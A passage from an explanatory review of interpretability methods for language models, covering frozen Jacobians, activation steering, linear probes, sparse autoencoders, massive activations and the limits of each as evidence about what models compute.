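where xi is the embedding of token i. The formula needs no constant because the linear layers in these models don't add one.

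Golden tested the formula on models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, up to Qwen 3 14B, which has about 14 billion weights. In double-precision arithmetic, the error was less than 10⁻¹³ of the output's size, which is no more than rounding error.

### The right value with the wrong slope

The frozen map gives the wrong slope for Swish at x = 1. The gate value there is sigmoid(1) = 0.731, so the frozen map is 0.731x. Swish's derivative is larger, at 0.928, because raising x also increases the gate value. The tangent line at that point is 0.928x − 0.197.

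| x | Swish(x) | Frozen map | Line with the ordinary slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 1.1 | 0.825 | 0.804 | 0.824 |
| 2 | 1.762 | 1.462 | 1.659 |
| −1 | −0.269 | −0.731 | −1.124 |

Both approximations are exact at x = 1. At 1.1, the frozen map's error is about 14 times as large as the ordinary slope's, and at −1 both are badly wrong. The frozen slope describes how the output would change if x changed and the gate did not, which is a different quantity from the derivative.

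The difference is clearer in normalization. Dividing the list (3, 4) by its root mean square, about 3.54, gives (0.85, 1.13). Doubling the list to (6, 8) also doubles its root mean square, so the output stays the same. But the frozen map still divides by 3.54, so its output doubles. The ordinary Jacobian correctly gives a slope of zero in this direction, so multiplying it by (3, 4) gives (0, 0) instead of the output.

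This helps to explain a comparison in Golden's paper, where the ordinary Jacobian times the input was far from the model's output, while the detached Jacobian times the input matched it. The ordinary Jacobian also matches the output exactly once we add the right constant, as in the table. The comparison therefore shows that freezing removes the need for a constant. It doesn't show that the frozen map better describes how the model behaves.

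A linear map can also easily match a network's output exactly at one point. At (3, 1) the distance network |x1 − x2| outputs 2, and the coefficients (1, −1), (0, 2) and (0.6, 0.2) all give 2 there. Only (1, −1) remains correct at nearby points. Golden's matrices are much less arbitrary than (0, 2), because they follow the multiplications the model carried out. That is some reason to think they describe the computation, but the tiny reconstruction error adds little further evidence.

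Within a linear region of a ReLU network, the frozen slope and the ordinary slope are the same because each ReLU's gate stays constant. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, used this to rewrite a ReLU classifier as a set of linear classifiers, each exact for every input in its region. They wanted interpretations to be exact and also consistent, meaning that similar inputs get similar explanations. Swish's gate changes whenever x changes, so a frozen map is exact at its own input but not throughout any region around it. Golden therefore calls the models "pointwise linear" instead of piecewise linear.

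### Why the gates took their values

Freezing the attention weights removes part of what an interpreter usually wants to explain. Suppose one step of attention collects the numbers 10 and 2 from two earlier tokens, with a weight of 0.5 on each. The result is 6, and the frozen map attributes 5 to the first token and 1 to the second. If a different current word had changed the query and made the weights 0.9 and 0.1, the result would have been 9.2. The current word affects the result by setting the weights, but the frozen map omits this effect because it treats the weights as constants.

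In the small networks that matched brackets, most of the task was selecting which earlier bracket to attend to. A frozen map of such a network would show that information came from the correct bracket, but not how the network selected that bracket.

Golden acknowledges that the detached Jacobian can be completely different at a nearby input, but argues that this matters less for language models because their inputs are always tokens, never points in between. This reasonably addresses the concern about tiny changes in an embedding, but people who interpret language models usually want to know what would happen if the prompt contained a different word. Replacing a word changes the input by a large amount, and the new prompt has its own gates and attention weights.

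### What the frozen matrices look like

Golden analyzed the matrices with singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into pairs of directions. Each pair has an input direction, an output direction and a strength called a singular value. If the strengths are S1, S2 and so on, from largest to smallest, the stable rank is

(S1² + S2² + …) / S1²

A matrix with a stable rank of 1 responds to only one input direction and produces only one output direction. For 100 short phrases, the average stable rank of the first token's matrix was 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. Golden concludes that language models operate in "extremely low-dimensional subspaces".

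That conclusion seems too strong. The rank of a matrix describes how it responds to all possible inputs, but each frozen matrix is valid for only one input. A different token would produce a different matrix, which could use a different output direction. A stable rank of 1.01 also allows a second pair with a tenth of the first's strength, and a weak direction can determine the output, as in the (10a, 0.1b) example.

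The directions can still be informative. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicted "most". Golden found the tokens closest to each direction, which included "most" and "first" on the output side, and "bridge", "Marin" and "is" on the input side, along with some unrelated words. In Qwen 3 14B, the same analysis found no intelligible tokens in the early layers, but from about layer 25 the tokens were clearly related to bridges and roads. This is some evidence about when the prediction forms, but it is weaker than evidence from a test that changes the model, because people can find themes in many lists of words.

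Golden also ran a small test of that kind, applying the middle-layer matrices for "The Golden Gate" to "Here is a painting of the". Qwen 3 8B then continued with the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. Golden takes this as confirmation that the matrices capture meaning, but a matrix with a stable rank close to 1 turns almost any input into a multiple of the same output direction. If the middle-layer matrices are like this, the test shows that their main output direction is related to the bridge, but not that a frozen map remains accurate for a new prompt.

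### Whether slopes agree from one prompt to the next

A local linear description would be much more useful if it stayed roughly the same across prompts. In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) tested whether it does, using ordinary Jacobians of single layers for the last token's state only. At each layer of Gemma-2-2B, they computed Jacobians for 50 inputs and compared every pair.

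Their score uses the strongest m output directions of each Jacobian. If the columns of P and Q are these directions, each multiplied by its strength, the score is

‖PᵀQ‖* / (‖P‖·‖Q‖)

where ‖·‖* is the sum of the singular values and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score ranges from 0 to 1. With m = 1, it is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, ignoring sign, so 0.8 corresponds to about 37 degrees and 0.5 to 60 degrees.

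For unrelated prompts, the scores reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and were lower in the middle layers. For prompts about the same concept, such as clouds, the middle-layer scores were about 0.5. Skifstad and colleagues report similar results for other models. The Jacobians are partly similar across prompts, but the middle layers are far from applying one fixed matrix.

The score also misses differences that matter for interpretation, because it compares the output directions of two Jacobians and ignores which inputs produce them. The distance network's two Jacobians have opposite signs, yet they get the maximum score of 1. So a high score doesn't show that an input has the same effect in two prompts, or even that its effects have the same sign.

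### How the error builds up over layers

Skifstad and colleagues wanted the Jacobians for steering, which means changing a model's behavior by adding something to its internal state as it runs. Their method works as follows:

1. Find a direction v for a behavior, such as avoiding toxic language, by subtracting the average state on examples without it from the average state on examples with it.
2. Compute each layer's Jacobian at the average state. From these, compute a matrix K for each layer using the linear quadratic regulator, a standard method in control theory that balances reaching a target against making large interventions.
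3. While the model runs, measure how strongly its state z points along v, compare this with a target β, and add (β − v·z)·Kv to the state.

The matrices K stay the same for every prompt, which saves a great deal of computation but introduces error. Skifstad and colleagues prove a bound on how far the state can drift from a reference path. If δi is the gap at layer i, the bound is

|δk| ≤ ‖Φ(k, 1)‖·|δ1| + Σ ‖Φ(k, i + 1)‖ · (|εi| + Li|δi|²/2)

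where the sum runs over the layers before k. Li measures how curved layer i is, and εi is an error that arises because an average of many states isn't a path the model would follow exactly. Φ(k, i + 1) combines the Jacobians of the layers in between, including the corrections from steering.

Because the gap is squared, halving it cuts the curvature error to a quarter. The Φ terms determine how later layers change that error. Suppose each of 26 layers multiplies the accumulated error by 0.8 and then adds an error of 1. The total never exceeds 5. If the multiplier is 1.1 instead, the total reaches about 109. A linear approximation that is good at every layer can therefore be poor for the whole network.

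In ten test runs on Gemma-2-2B, the drift stayed within the bound at every layer. This is limited evidence of linearity. Skifstad and colleagues estimated Li from the largest curvature in a sample, so the bound isn't guaranteed for other prompts. Steering also kept pulling the state back towards the reference path during these runs, so the test doesn't show how quickly a linear approximation would drift without correction.

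The steering worked well. The table compares it with a simpler controller that has the same targets and also reacts to the measured gap, but doesn't use Jacobians.

| Model | Toxic outputs: unsteered | Without Jacobians | With Jacobians | Truthfulness score: unsteered | Without Jacobians | With Jacobians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16% | 0.80% | 0.18% | 48.6 | 58.3 | 67.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14% | 0.66% | 0.12% | 46.2 | 63.0 | 63.6 |
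| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26% | 0.60% | 0.12% | 53.2 | 61.5 | 76.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 3.72% | 0.28% | 0.22% | 55.3 | 78.5 | 84.7 |

The truthfulness score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. The Jacobians helped in every row, so they seem to contain information about how a change spreads through the layers. But feedback alone achieved most of the reduction in toxic outputs. A controller with feedback can work well with a rough model, as a thermostat can without an accurate model of the room, so good control is only modest evidence that the linear description is accurate.

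### When a fixed direction has an uneven effect

A simpler way to steer a model is to add the same vector to its state for every prompt. The effect of a small vector s on the output is roughly J(x)s, which varies with the prompt because the Jacobian J(x) does.

In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) studied how uneven the effect of steering is in Llama 2-7B-Chat, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behavior and personality. For each behavior, the steering vector was the average difference between the model's states for answers that showed the behavior and answers that didn't. Adding the vector worked on average for many behaviors, but not reliably. Braun cites earlier work by Tan and others in which steering had no effect on some inputs and the opposite of the intended effect on others.

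Two measurements predicted which behaviors could be steered reliably. One was how closely the individual differences agreed in direction with their average. Suppose the difference is (1, 2) for half the examples and (1, −2) for the other half. The average is (1, 0), and its cosine with each difference is only 0.45. Adding (1, 0) to every state misses the larger part of the change, the second coordinate, which has opposite signs in the two halves.

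The other predictor was how well the states with and without the behavior separated along the steering direction. One measure is the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the spread within each group. If both groups are normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold can classify 69% of the states correctly when this ratio is 1, and 93% when it is 3.

Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction is a poor approximation to how the model represents a behavior. The results fit this explanation but don't establish it, because noisy examples or a badly defined behavior would also reduce agreement and separation. The experiments cover only one model, released in 2023. Researchers can make both measurements before relying on a direction, and they take little compute.

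Braun also built vectors for the same behavior from seven kinds of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, so a direction that steers a behavior is not necessarily *the* direction in which the model represents it.

### One linear model for the whole network

A researcher could fit one linear model, called a linear surrogate, to a network's outputs over many inputs, rather than compute a new matrix for each prompt. A linear surrogate is very unlikely to reproduce a large language model, because it would have to give a word the same effect in every sentence. Small networks for tabular data are a fairer test of linear surrogates.

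Eshbaugh (2025), in *Fidelity Isn't Accuracy*, defines a network's linearity score as

1 − (average squared gap between network and surrogate) / (variance of the network's output)

A score of 1 means the surrogate matches the network perfectly, and a score of 0 means it does no better than a constant. Eshbaugh compared this score with R², the same kind of measure applied to how well each model predicted the actual data.

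| Data | Linear model trained on the data | Network | Surrogate of the network | Linearity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x·sin(x) plus noise | −0.01 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Medical insurance costs | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Strength of concrete | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| California house prices | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.70 |

On the insurance data, the surrogate reproduced 92% of the variance in the network's output but lost the network's whole advantage over an ordinary linear model. (Eshbaugh's text gives the surrogate a much lower accuracy of 0.67 on these data, but repeated runs agree with the table, so that number is probably a slip.)

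Eshbaugh rightly treats the lost accuracy as a warning about surrogates, but the loss was also inevitable, because a linear surrogate can't predict the data better than the best linear model. If the network has learned the average outcome for each input, least squares gives the same coefficients whether we fit them to the network's outputs or to the data. The surrogate then describes the linear part of the data and captures almost nothing specific to the network. The figures are consistent with this, since the two linear models have nearly the same accuracy in every row.

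A linear surrogate can also score high and still miss the cases an interpreter cares about most. Suppose a network's output is x, which has variance 1, plus an extra 1 on a rare 1% of inputs that no linear term can pick out. A linear surrogate scores 0.99 but misses the extra 1 on those inputs. A low score doesn't mean that a function is hard to understand, either. A linear surrogate for the network trained on x·sin(x) scores about zero, but a plot of the network's output against its single input shows everything it does.

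### What a local map is worth to an interpreter

A linear model with 3,072 inputs and one output has 3,072 coefficients and a constant, which apply to every input. In Llama 3.2 3B, the detached Jacobian for an eight-token prompt consists of eight 3,072-by-3,072 matrices, or about 75 million numbers, for a single prediction. Golden could compute them in about ten seconds, so computing them isn't the main problem. Keeping only the few strongest directions shortens the description considerably, but someone then has to check that the rest don't matter.

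Golden suggests computing the maps for many predictions and looking for patterns. This seems the most promising use of them, because a pattern that recurs across prompts would help explain many predictions, much as a coefficient in a linear model helps explain all of them. The agreement that Skifstad and colleagues measured gives some reason to expect such patterns, especially in early and late layers, although they used ordinary Jacobians rather than frozen ones like Golden's.

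For a single prompt, a frozen map can show how much each token contributed, given the gates and attention weights the model used, which helps trace the source of a wrong answer. An ordinary Jacobian is better for estimating the effect of a small change to the input. Changing a word and rerunning the model is a safer way to learn what a different word would do. Comparing the new output with the frozen map's prediction would also show how well the map works beyond its own prompt.

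## What probes, sparse autoencoders and plots show in large trained models

People who interpret large models often study which features a hidden layer stores, and in what form, rather than the whole map from prompt to output. Most of this work assumes that networks store features as directions, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. The evidence supports a modest version of this hypothesis, since many features can be read linearly but some lie on curves. The strongest direction in a representation may also carry almost no information about the text.

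### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis has weaker and stronger forms. In the weak form, many important features can be read from a representation by taking a weighted sum of its numbers. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, states the hypothesis roughly this way. In the strong form, the whole representation is a sum of nearly perpendicular directions, with few active at once, and each direction stands for something a person would recognize. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point out that the other properties don't guarantee that people will recognize what the directions stand for. A large set of nearly perpendicular directions, each rarely active, can still mean nothing to a person.

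Word embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers. In a classic 2013 result, Tomas Mikolov and others showed that taking the list for "king", subtracting the one for "man" and adding the one for "woman" gives roughly the list for "queen" (recounted in Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025, *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*).

A more direct test for current kinds of model is whether a nonlinear probe reads a feature better than a linear one. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) trained both kinds of probe to tell true answers from false ones, using the internal states of three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The score was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true answer gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen false one. On four data sets, the best linear probes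 scored between 0.904 and 1.000, and small neural networks trained on the same states scored at most 0.01 higher. The linear probes therefore seem to capture nearly all that either kind could find, although about 280 training examples may be too few for a nonlinear probe to show an advantage.

Steering adds evidence of another kind. It often changes a model's behavior as intended, so some of these directions affect what the model does.

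### A random network can pass the probe test

*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) argues that an accurate linear probe doesn't show that a network has learned a feature as one of the main axes of its representation, though people often draw that conclusion. A linear probe can also predict the feature accurately from a wide enough network with random weights.

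Each number in a random network's representation is some nonlinear function of the input. A probe can compute any weighted sum of these functions. If there are enough different functions, some weighted sum comes close to almost any smooth target, just as a sum of enough waves can approximate almost any curve.

A small example shows what a perfect probe can miss. Let z be uniform between −1 and 1, and let the representation be

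(z, cos πz, cos 2πz, cos 3πz)

A probe recovers z exactly by reading the first coordinate. But z has variance 1/3, each cosine has variance 1/2, and the cosines are uncorrelated with z and with one another. A linear function of z can therefore predict only

(1/3) / (1/3 + 3/2) = 2/11

of the representation's variance, or 18%. PCA ranks all three cosines ahead of z. Because cosines have the same value at z and −z, a plot of the first two components puts z and −z at the same point.

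Kutluozen and colleagues propose three further tests:

- **Reverse predictivity.** How much of the variance in the representation can a linear function of the features predict? In the example it is 18%.
- **Spectral concentration.** How far are the leading principal components linear functions of the features? In the example, the first component isn't one at all.
- **Generalization.** Does a probe trained under one condition still work under another?

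They call a representation a linear world model of some features if those features linearly account for nearly all of its variance. This is a much stronger claim than saying that a probe can read the features.

In a simulation, Kutluozen and colleagues passed two variables through 256 random cosines and then through a ReLU network. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a probe could read both variables almost perfectly even if the weights were random. With 1,024 units, the results were:

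| Network | R² of the probe | Reverse predictivity |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | about 1 | about 0.2 |
| Trained to report the variables | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| The same, with a penalty on large weights | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Reading a variable from a direction with little variance takes a large weight, so the penalty pushes the network to give the variables more variance. The resulting representation was almost perfectly flat, although the network computing it was far from linear, with 2,000 test inputs falling into an average of 1,988 different activation regions.

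### What the same tests found in image models

Kutluozen and colleagues then tested image models, with both trained and random weights, on drawings of four people and two animals whose twelve position coordinates they knew. For Meta's DINOv3-B/16, the probe had an R² of 0.88 on the trained version. On the random version it had an R² of 0.33, or 0.66 when better tuned. Training still made a clear difference to the probe's results at this size.

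Reverse predictivity was 0.18 for DINOv3 and 0.02 for the random version. The maximum possible score is below 1, because twelve coordinates can't linearly account for more variance than the first twelve principal components do. In one of the two drawing styles, this limit was 0.61. DINOv3 reached 35% of it, and the random version reached 5%.

To check whether the probes generalized, the researchers trained them on one drawing style and tested them on the other. The correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for DINOv3 and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the random version. Even DINOv3's predictions were on the wrong scale in the new style. Recalibrating them on half of the new drawings gave an R² of only 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other.

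Positions are therefore easy to read from DINOv3 but do not dominate its representation, which isn't surprising because a general-purpose image model also has to represent color, texture and much else. Within the DINOv3 family, probes were more accurate on larger models, but reverse predictivity was lower. On two standard collections of simple images, trained networks had lower reverse predictivity than random ones, partly because the random networks' variance was concentrated in very few components.

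A feature with a low score can still be important, as the (10a, 0.1b) example shows. The results are good evidence that an accurate probe doesn't prove a feature is a main axis, but they don't refute the weak form of the hypothesis. Kutluozen and colleagues tested only image models and suggest applying the same tests to language models.

### How a sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition

A linear probe needs labeled examples, so it can find only the features someone thought to label. A sparse autoencoder looks for features without labels. It takes a representation x and computes

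z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)
x̂ = b + Dz

where E and D are matrices and b and c are constants. The list z is usually several times as long as x. Each column of D is the direction of one candidate feature, and the matching number in z is that feature's strength. Training minimizes

|x − x̂|² + λ·(sum of the numbers in z)

The first term makes the reconstruction x̂ close to x, and the second favors using few features. Another common version, TopK, drops the second term and keeps only the k largest numbers in z. If the network stores its features in superposition and few are active at once, the columns of D should ideally match the directions that represent those features.

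Minimizing the loss doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder recovers the true features. When features 1 and 2 of the three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart, are both active at strength 1, the representation is (0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder with the true directions needs two active features to reproduce it, with a penalty of 2λ, while an autoencoder with one direction for the pair needs only one, with a penalty of λ. If the two features occur together often enough, the loss is lower with a single "feature" that mixes them.

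When sparse autoencoders are tested on data with known features, their success depends heavily on the settings. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes one such test with 128 features. A TopK autoencoder recovered 98.4% of them when it kept 20 units active, but 23.4% when it kept 50. Another method, which aims for a chosen range of activation frequencies, recovered 100% when that range covered the true frequencies and 3.9% when it didn't. Nobody knows the right settings for a language model in advance, because they depend on the features the autoencoder is supposed to discover.

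### Scoring features when nobody knows the answer

When the features aren't known, researchers use indirect scores. In one popular method, they give a language model some texts on which a feature is active and ask it to describe the feature. The same model or another one then uses the description to predict where the feature will be active in new texts.

A good score for an autoencoder's feature can't establish that the feature reflects something the model learned. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that Thomas Heap and others trained autoencoders on language models with random weights and, in several settings, found average scores similar to those for trained models. A random network still receives a different input for each word, so an autoencoder can find a clear feature for a particular word even though the network has learned nothing.

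Chiaburu and colleagues compared several scores for autoencoders trained on image models, including reconstruction accuracy, sparsity and an adapted version of the description test. They found no correlation among the established scores, or between these scores and the description test.

### Whether two training runs find the same features

Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on Llama-3-8B, changing only the autoencoders' random starting weights between runs, and found that only about 30% of the features matched. If an autoencoder discovers the features a network uses, a second run should find them again.

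Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) report in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that more training data helps. They trained autoencoders on the states of Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, and compared each with one trained on 500 million tokens. They counted a feature as shared if its reading and writing directions both had an overlap above 0.7 with those of the same feature in the 500-million-token run.

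| Training tokens | Shared features, BatchTopK (a TopK variant) | Shared features, ReLU version |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction quality came close to that of the 500-million-token version much earlier. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce representations accurately using largely different features. Features that match more weakly may have little in common. In one pair with an overlap between 0.4 and 0.6, one feature responded to medical topics such as cancer and the other to mathematical expressions and code. Even features that meet the 0.7 threshold can differ in direction by up to 46 degrees.

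Work by Gleb Gerasimov and others, cited by Ghosh and colleagues, allows a more favorable reading. It shows that unstable features tend to lie in low-dimensional subspaces that do recur between runs. Two autoencoders may then be describing the same subspace with different axes. If so, the subspace reflects the network, while the individual features partly reflect the run, and naming each feature would read too much into them.

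### Where sparse autoencoders have been useful

Simpler methods often do better than sparse autoencoders when a researcher already knows what to look for. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a test of controlling the language in which Llama-3.1-8B answers. A direction computed from the average difference between states scored 84.5, compared with 42.3 for the same approach using autoencoder features. The two methods used different layers, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the autoencoder. In text classification, the apparent advantage of autoencoder features shrank when researchers let the competing probe combine information from all the tokens.

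For a known target, the survey recommends starting with a well-tuned probe, or with a simple direction if the goal is control. The case for autoencoders is stronger when nobody knows which features matter. In the best example, a study of how a language model counts characters, the researchers first tried probes and edits to the model's states without looking at learned features, and made little progress. They later realized they had been training probes for the wrong quantities.

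### How a model counts characters

Many documents have a fixed line width, so a language model that predicts their text has to predict where lines break. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, does this. Suppose lines are at most 50 characters long and the current one has 42. Adding a space and "tin" would bring it to 46, which fits. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line. The model receives only tokens, so it has to work out their lengths and add them up.

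In one experiment, a language model read ordinary prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, it predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability. A linear probe on an early layer predicted the number of characters so far with an R² of 0.985. This fit does not establish that the model stores the count along a straight line.

Gurnee and colleagues used a variant of the sparse autoencoder with 10 million features and found ten features that each responded to a range of character counts. For example, one was active between roughly 35 and 55 characters and another between 45 and 65. These overlapping ranges became wider as the count grew. The pattern suggests that as the count increases, the model's representation of it moves along a curve from one feature's direction to the next.

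To look at the curve, they averaged the layer-2 states for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the 150 averages. The first six components explained 95% of the variance. The averages formed a helix-like curve when plotted on the first three components and a more complicated twist on the next three.

The plot alone would be weak evidence, because PCA also draws smooth curves from random walks. By the formula for long random walks in high dimensions, the first six components hold about 91% of the variance, which isn't far from 95%. Gurnee and colleagues therefore intervened on the model in two ways:

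- **Removing the subspace.** They set the components in the counting subspace to zero. This greatly worsened the model's predictions when the next token was a line break but had little effect otherwise. As a control, they removed random subspaces of the same size.
- **Changing the count.** In the aluminum example, they subtracted the average state for the true count and added the average state for a different one. Making this change only within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

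The second experiment is especially convincing because the researchers chose a new count and could predict what the model should do with it.

### Why a curve is useful for counting

If character counts lie along a straight line, a linear reading can only rise or fall steadily with the count. It can detect "more than 40 characters" but can't peak at exactly 42. If the counts lie on a circle, a reading along the direction for 42 peaks at 42 and falls off on both sides. One dimension is therefore too few, but a separate dimension for each of 150 counts would be wasteful, so a curve in six dimensions is a compromise.

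Curves also help attention compare two counts. In a simplified version, suppose the model stores the current count c and the line width w as angles α(c) and α(w) on two circles. An attention step multiplies a query by a key, coordinate by coordinate, and adds the products. If the weights first rotate one circle by an angle δ, the result is

cos(α(w) − α(c) − δ)

The product is largest when the two angles differ by δ, which happens when a particular number of characters remain. If the counts lay on straight lines, the product would grow with both numbers. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that rotate one counting curve to line up with the other at different offsets. Together, these heads give a precise estimate of how many characters remain.

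The model then represents the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions. The line should break when the next word is longer than the remaining space, a condition that is linear in these two quantities. In the example, 8 characters remain and " aluminum" takes 9 with its space, so the word does not fit.

The researchers also tested their account by using it to find character sequences that disrupt the counting, which they compare to visual illusions. Their work is one of the clearest cases of a low-dimensional picture leading to an explanation of a computation. But the task was well suited to this approach, because the researchers knew which quantity to plot and could count it exactly. They warn that the approach takes a lot of researcher time and is hard to apply to concepts that aren't simple numbers.

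### Curved representations of time and place

Modell has developed a probe that looks for such curves with less guesswork. An ordinary probe predicts a quantity that the researcher has fixed, such as the year a song came out. Modell's Manifold Probe also learns which functions of the year are easiest to predict. It chooses a smooth function f, weights w and a constant b to minimize

Σ (f(year) − w·x − b)²

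plus penalties for complicated functions and large weights, where the sum covers all the examples. The function must have average 0 and variance 1, since otherwise f = 0 would give a perfect but useless fit. After finding one function, the probe looks for another that is uncorrelated with it, and so on. It then estimates the direction u that writes each function into the representation. The curve is

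u1·f1(year) + u2·f2(year) + …

Modell fitted the probe to Llama 2-7b on half of 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020, and tested it on the other half. The first function was close to the year itself, which agrees with earlier evidence that the model represents time linearly. Several other functions were also readable, and some approximately separated the decades, with R² values of 0.34 to 0.44 on the test half for the five clearest. For 17,381 places in the United States, Modell found functions that picked out individual states. One function of location was easier to predict than either latitude or longitude.

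To test whether the model uses the curve, Modell added points on a three-dimensional version of it to the model's state for 1,400 works from the test half. This made the model more likely to give a release date within two years of the target year. The size of the effect depended heavily on the target year. The effect was strongest at layer 8 or 14, depending on the work's decade, and had vanished by layer 20.

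This is good evidence that the model uses these directions. Showing that it also uses the curvature would require comparing these results with steering along a straight line from early to late years. The method also assumes that the year is independent of everything else in the text, which can only be roughly true because musical styles and film genres change over time. For large models, the probe may need tens of thousands of labeled examples.

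### When a few huge values dominate the representation

Some internal state vectors in language models are far longer than the rest. Ning and colleagues found large spikes in length at the first position in a text in GPT-2 and LLaMa-7B. These values, called massive activations, appear to give attention steps somewhere to put their weight when no other token is relevant. They are important to the model's computation but carry little information about what the text means.

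They can easily take over PCA. Suppose a text has 128 tokens. The states of 127 have length 10 and point in varied directions, while the first token's state has length 1,000. The variance due to that one token is about

(1/128)·(127/128)·1,000² ≈ 7,750

compared with about 100 for everything else. The first principal component then holds almost 99% of the variance, and a plot shows one distant point beside a tight clump. Ning and colleagues warn that a few outliers can hide the structure among all the other points. Rescaling every state to the same length prevents this.

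Sparse autoencoders have the same problem, as Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show in ten language models with up to 70 billion weights. In the middle layers, the first component held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. An autoencoder that reconstructs this one component well gets an excellent score however poorly it reconstructs the rest. If w is the component's share of the variance, the unexplained share of everything else is roughly

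unexplained share of the total / (1 − w)

For Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoder explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained.

The dominant component also distorts which features look important. Let it point along (1, 0). An autoencoder can reproduce a signal of strength 1 along it in many ways:

| Feature directions | Strength of each | Sum of strengths |
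|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) | 0.625 | 1.25 |
| (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) | 0.833 | 1.67 |

All three pairs are exact, and TopK does not favor any of them, so each training run ends up with different features. Removing one feature of the last pair leaves (0.5, −0.67), where −0.67 is an error that the removed feature used to cancel. The removal therefore does a lot of damage, which makes the feature look important.

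Delisle and Tan found this pattern when they ranked features by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Adding a penalty on the sum of strengths, which favors the first row of the table, raised the share of top features with a match from 6.4% to 94.9%.

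The proposed remedy is to remove the first component before training the autoencoder and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 features then recurred in other runs. But recurring features are not necessarily useful. In a test of switching a model's preference between "is" and "are", editing five top features succeeded 37.5% of the time in Pythia-1.4B after the remedy, but only 7.1% in GPT-2 and 2% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Before the remedy, the edits never worked in any of the three models. The share of all features that recur stayed between 44% and 68%, so massive activations explain the instability at the top of the ranking but not the instability of autoencoders in general.

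The problem doesn't affect every model or autoencoder. In two Gemma models, where the first component accounted for less of the variance, the most important features recurred at high rates without any repair. Several published sets of autoencoders avoid most of the distortion because their developers rescaled the states or removed extreme ones. Leaving out the first token is a less reliable fix. It reduced the first component's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7%.

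### A t-SNE plot offered as confirmation

Besides training probes, Aiersilan plotted the layer-14 states of Llama-3.1-8B with t-SNE. True and false answers formed distinct clusters. Aiersilan describes this as consistent with the probe's AUROC of 0.914, but the plot adds very little to the probe result.

The probes were trained on about 280 answers, and each state has 4,096 dimensions. With fewer points than dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate the training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random, so the important test is whether the same rule works on new answers. The AUROC measures this, unlike a plot of the data, because it is computed on answers held out of training.

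Mixed colors in the t-SNE plot would not have refuted the AUROC either, since t-SNE can miss features that a network computes. The gaps between its clusters also don't measure separation. For a better geometric check in the same study, Aiersilan used all 4,096 dimensions and divided the distance between the average true and average false state by the spread within each group. This ratio rose through the early layers and leveled off around the layers where the probes did best.

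Aiersilan's held-out score is somewhat optimistic because it comes from the best of 33 layers, measured on about 80 answers. In one of the data sets, a language model had written the false answers, so the near-perfect scores there could partly reflect writing style. Differences in style would also produce clusters in a t-SNE plot. Neither the probe nor the plot shows whether the model uses the direction when it writes an answer.

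### What an intervention has to control for

The counting study is more convincing than the t-SNE plot mainly because the researchers changed the model's internal state and observed the effect. But a successful intervention can also mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample by Aleksandar Makelov and others that can be reproduced with just two numbers.

Suppose a model's state is (a, b). The value of a is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but no later layer uses it. The value of b is 0 for every statement, and the model's output equals b. A researcher takes the state of a true statement, (1, 0), and replaces its component along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) with that of a false statement, (−1, 0). The result is (0, −1), so the output changes from 0 to −1. Because a has no effect on the output and b never varied until the researcher changed it, the experiment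 wrongly suggests that the model uses the diagonal direction to represent truth.

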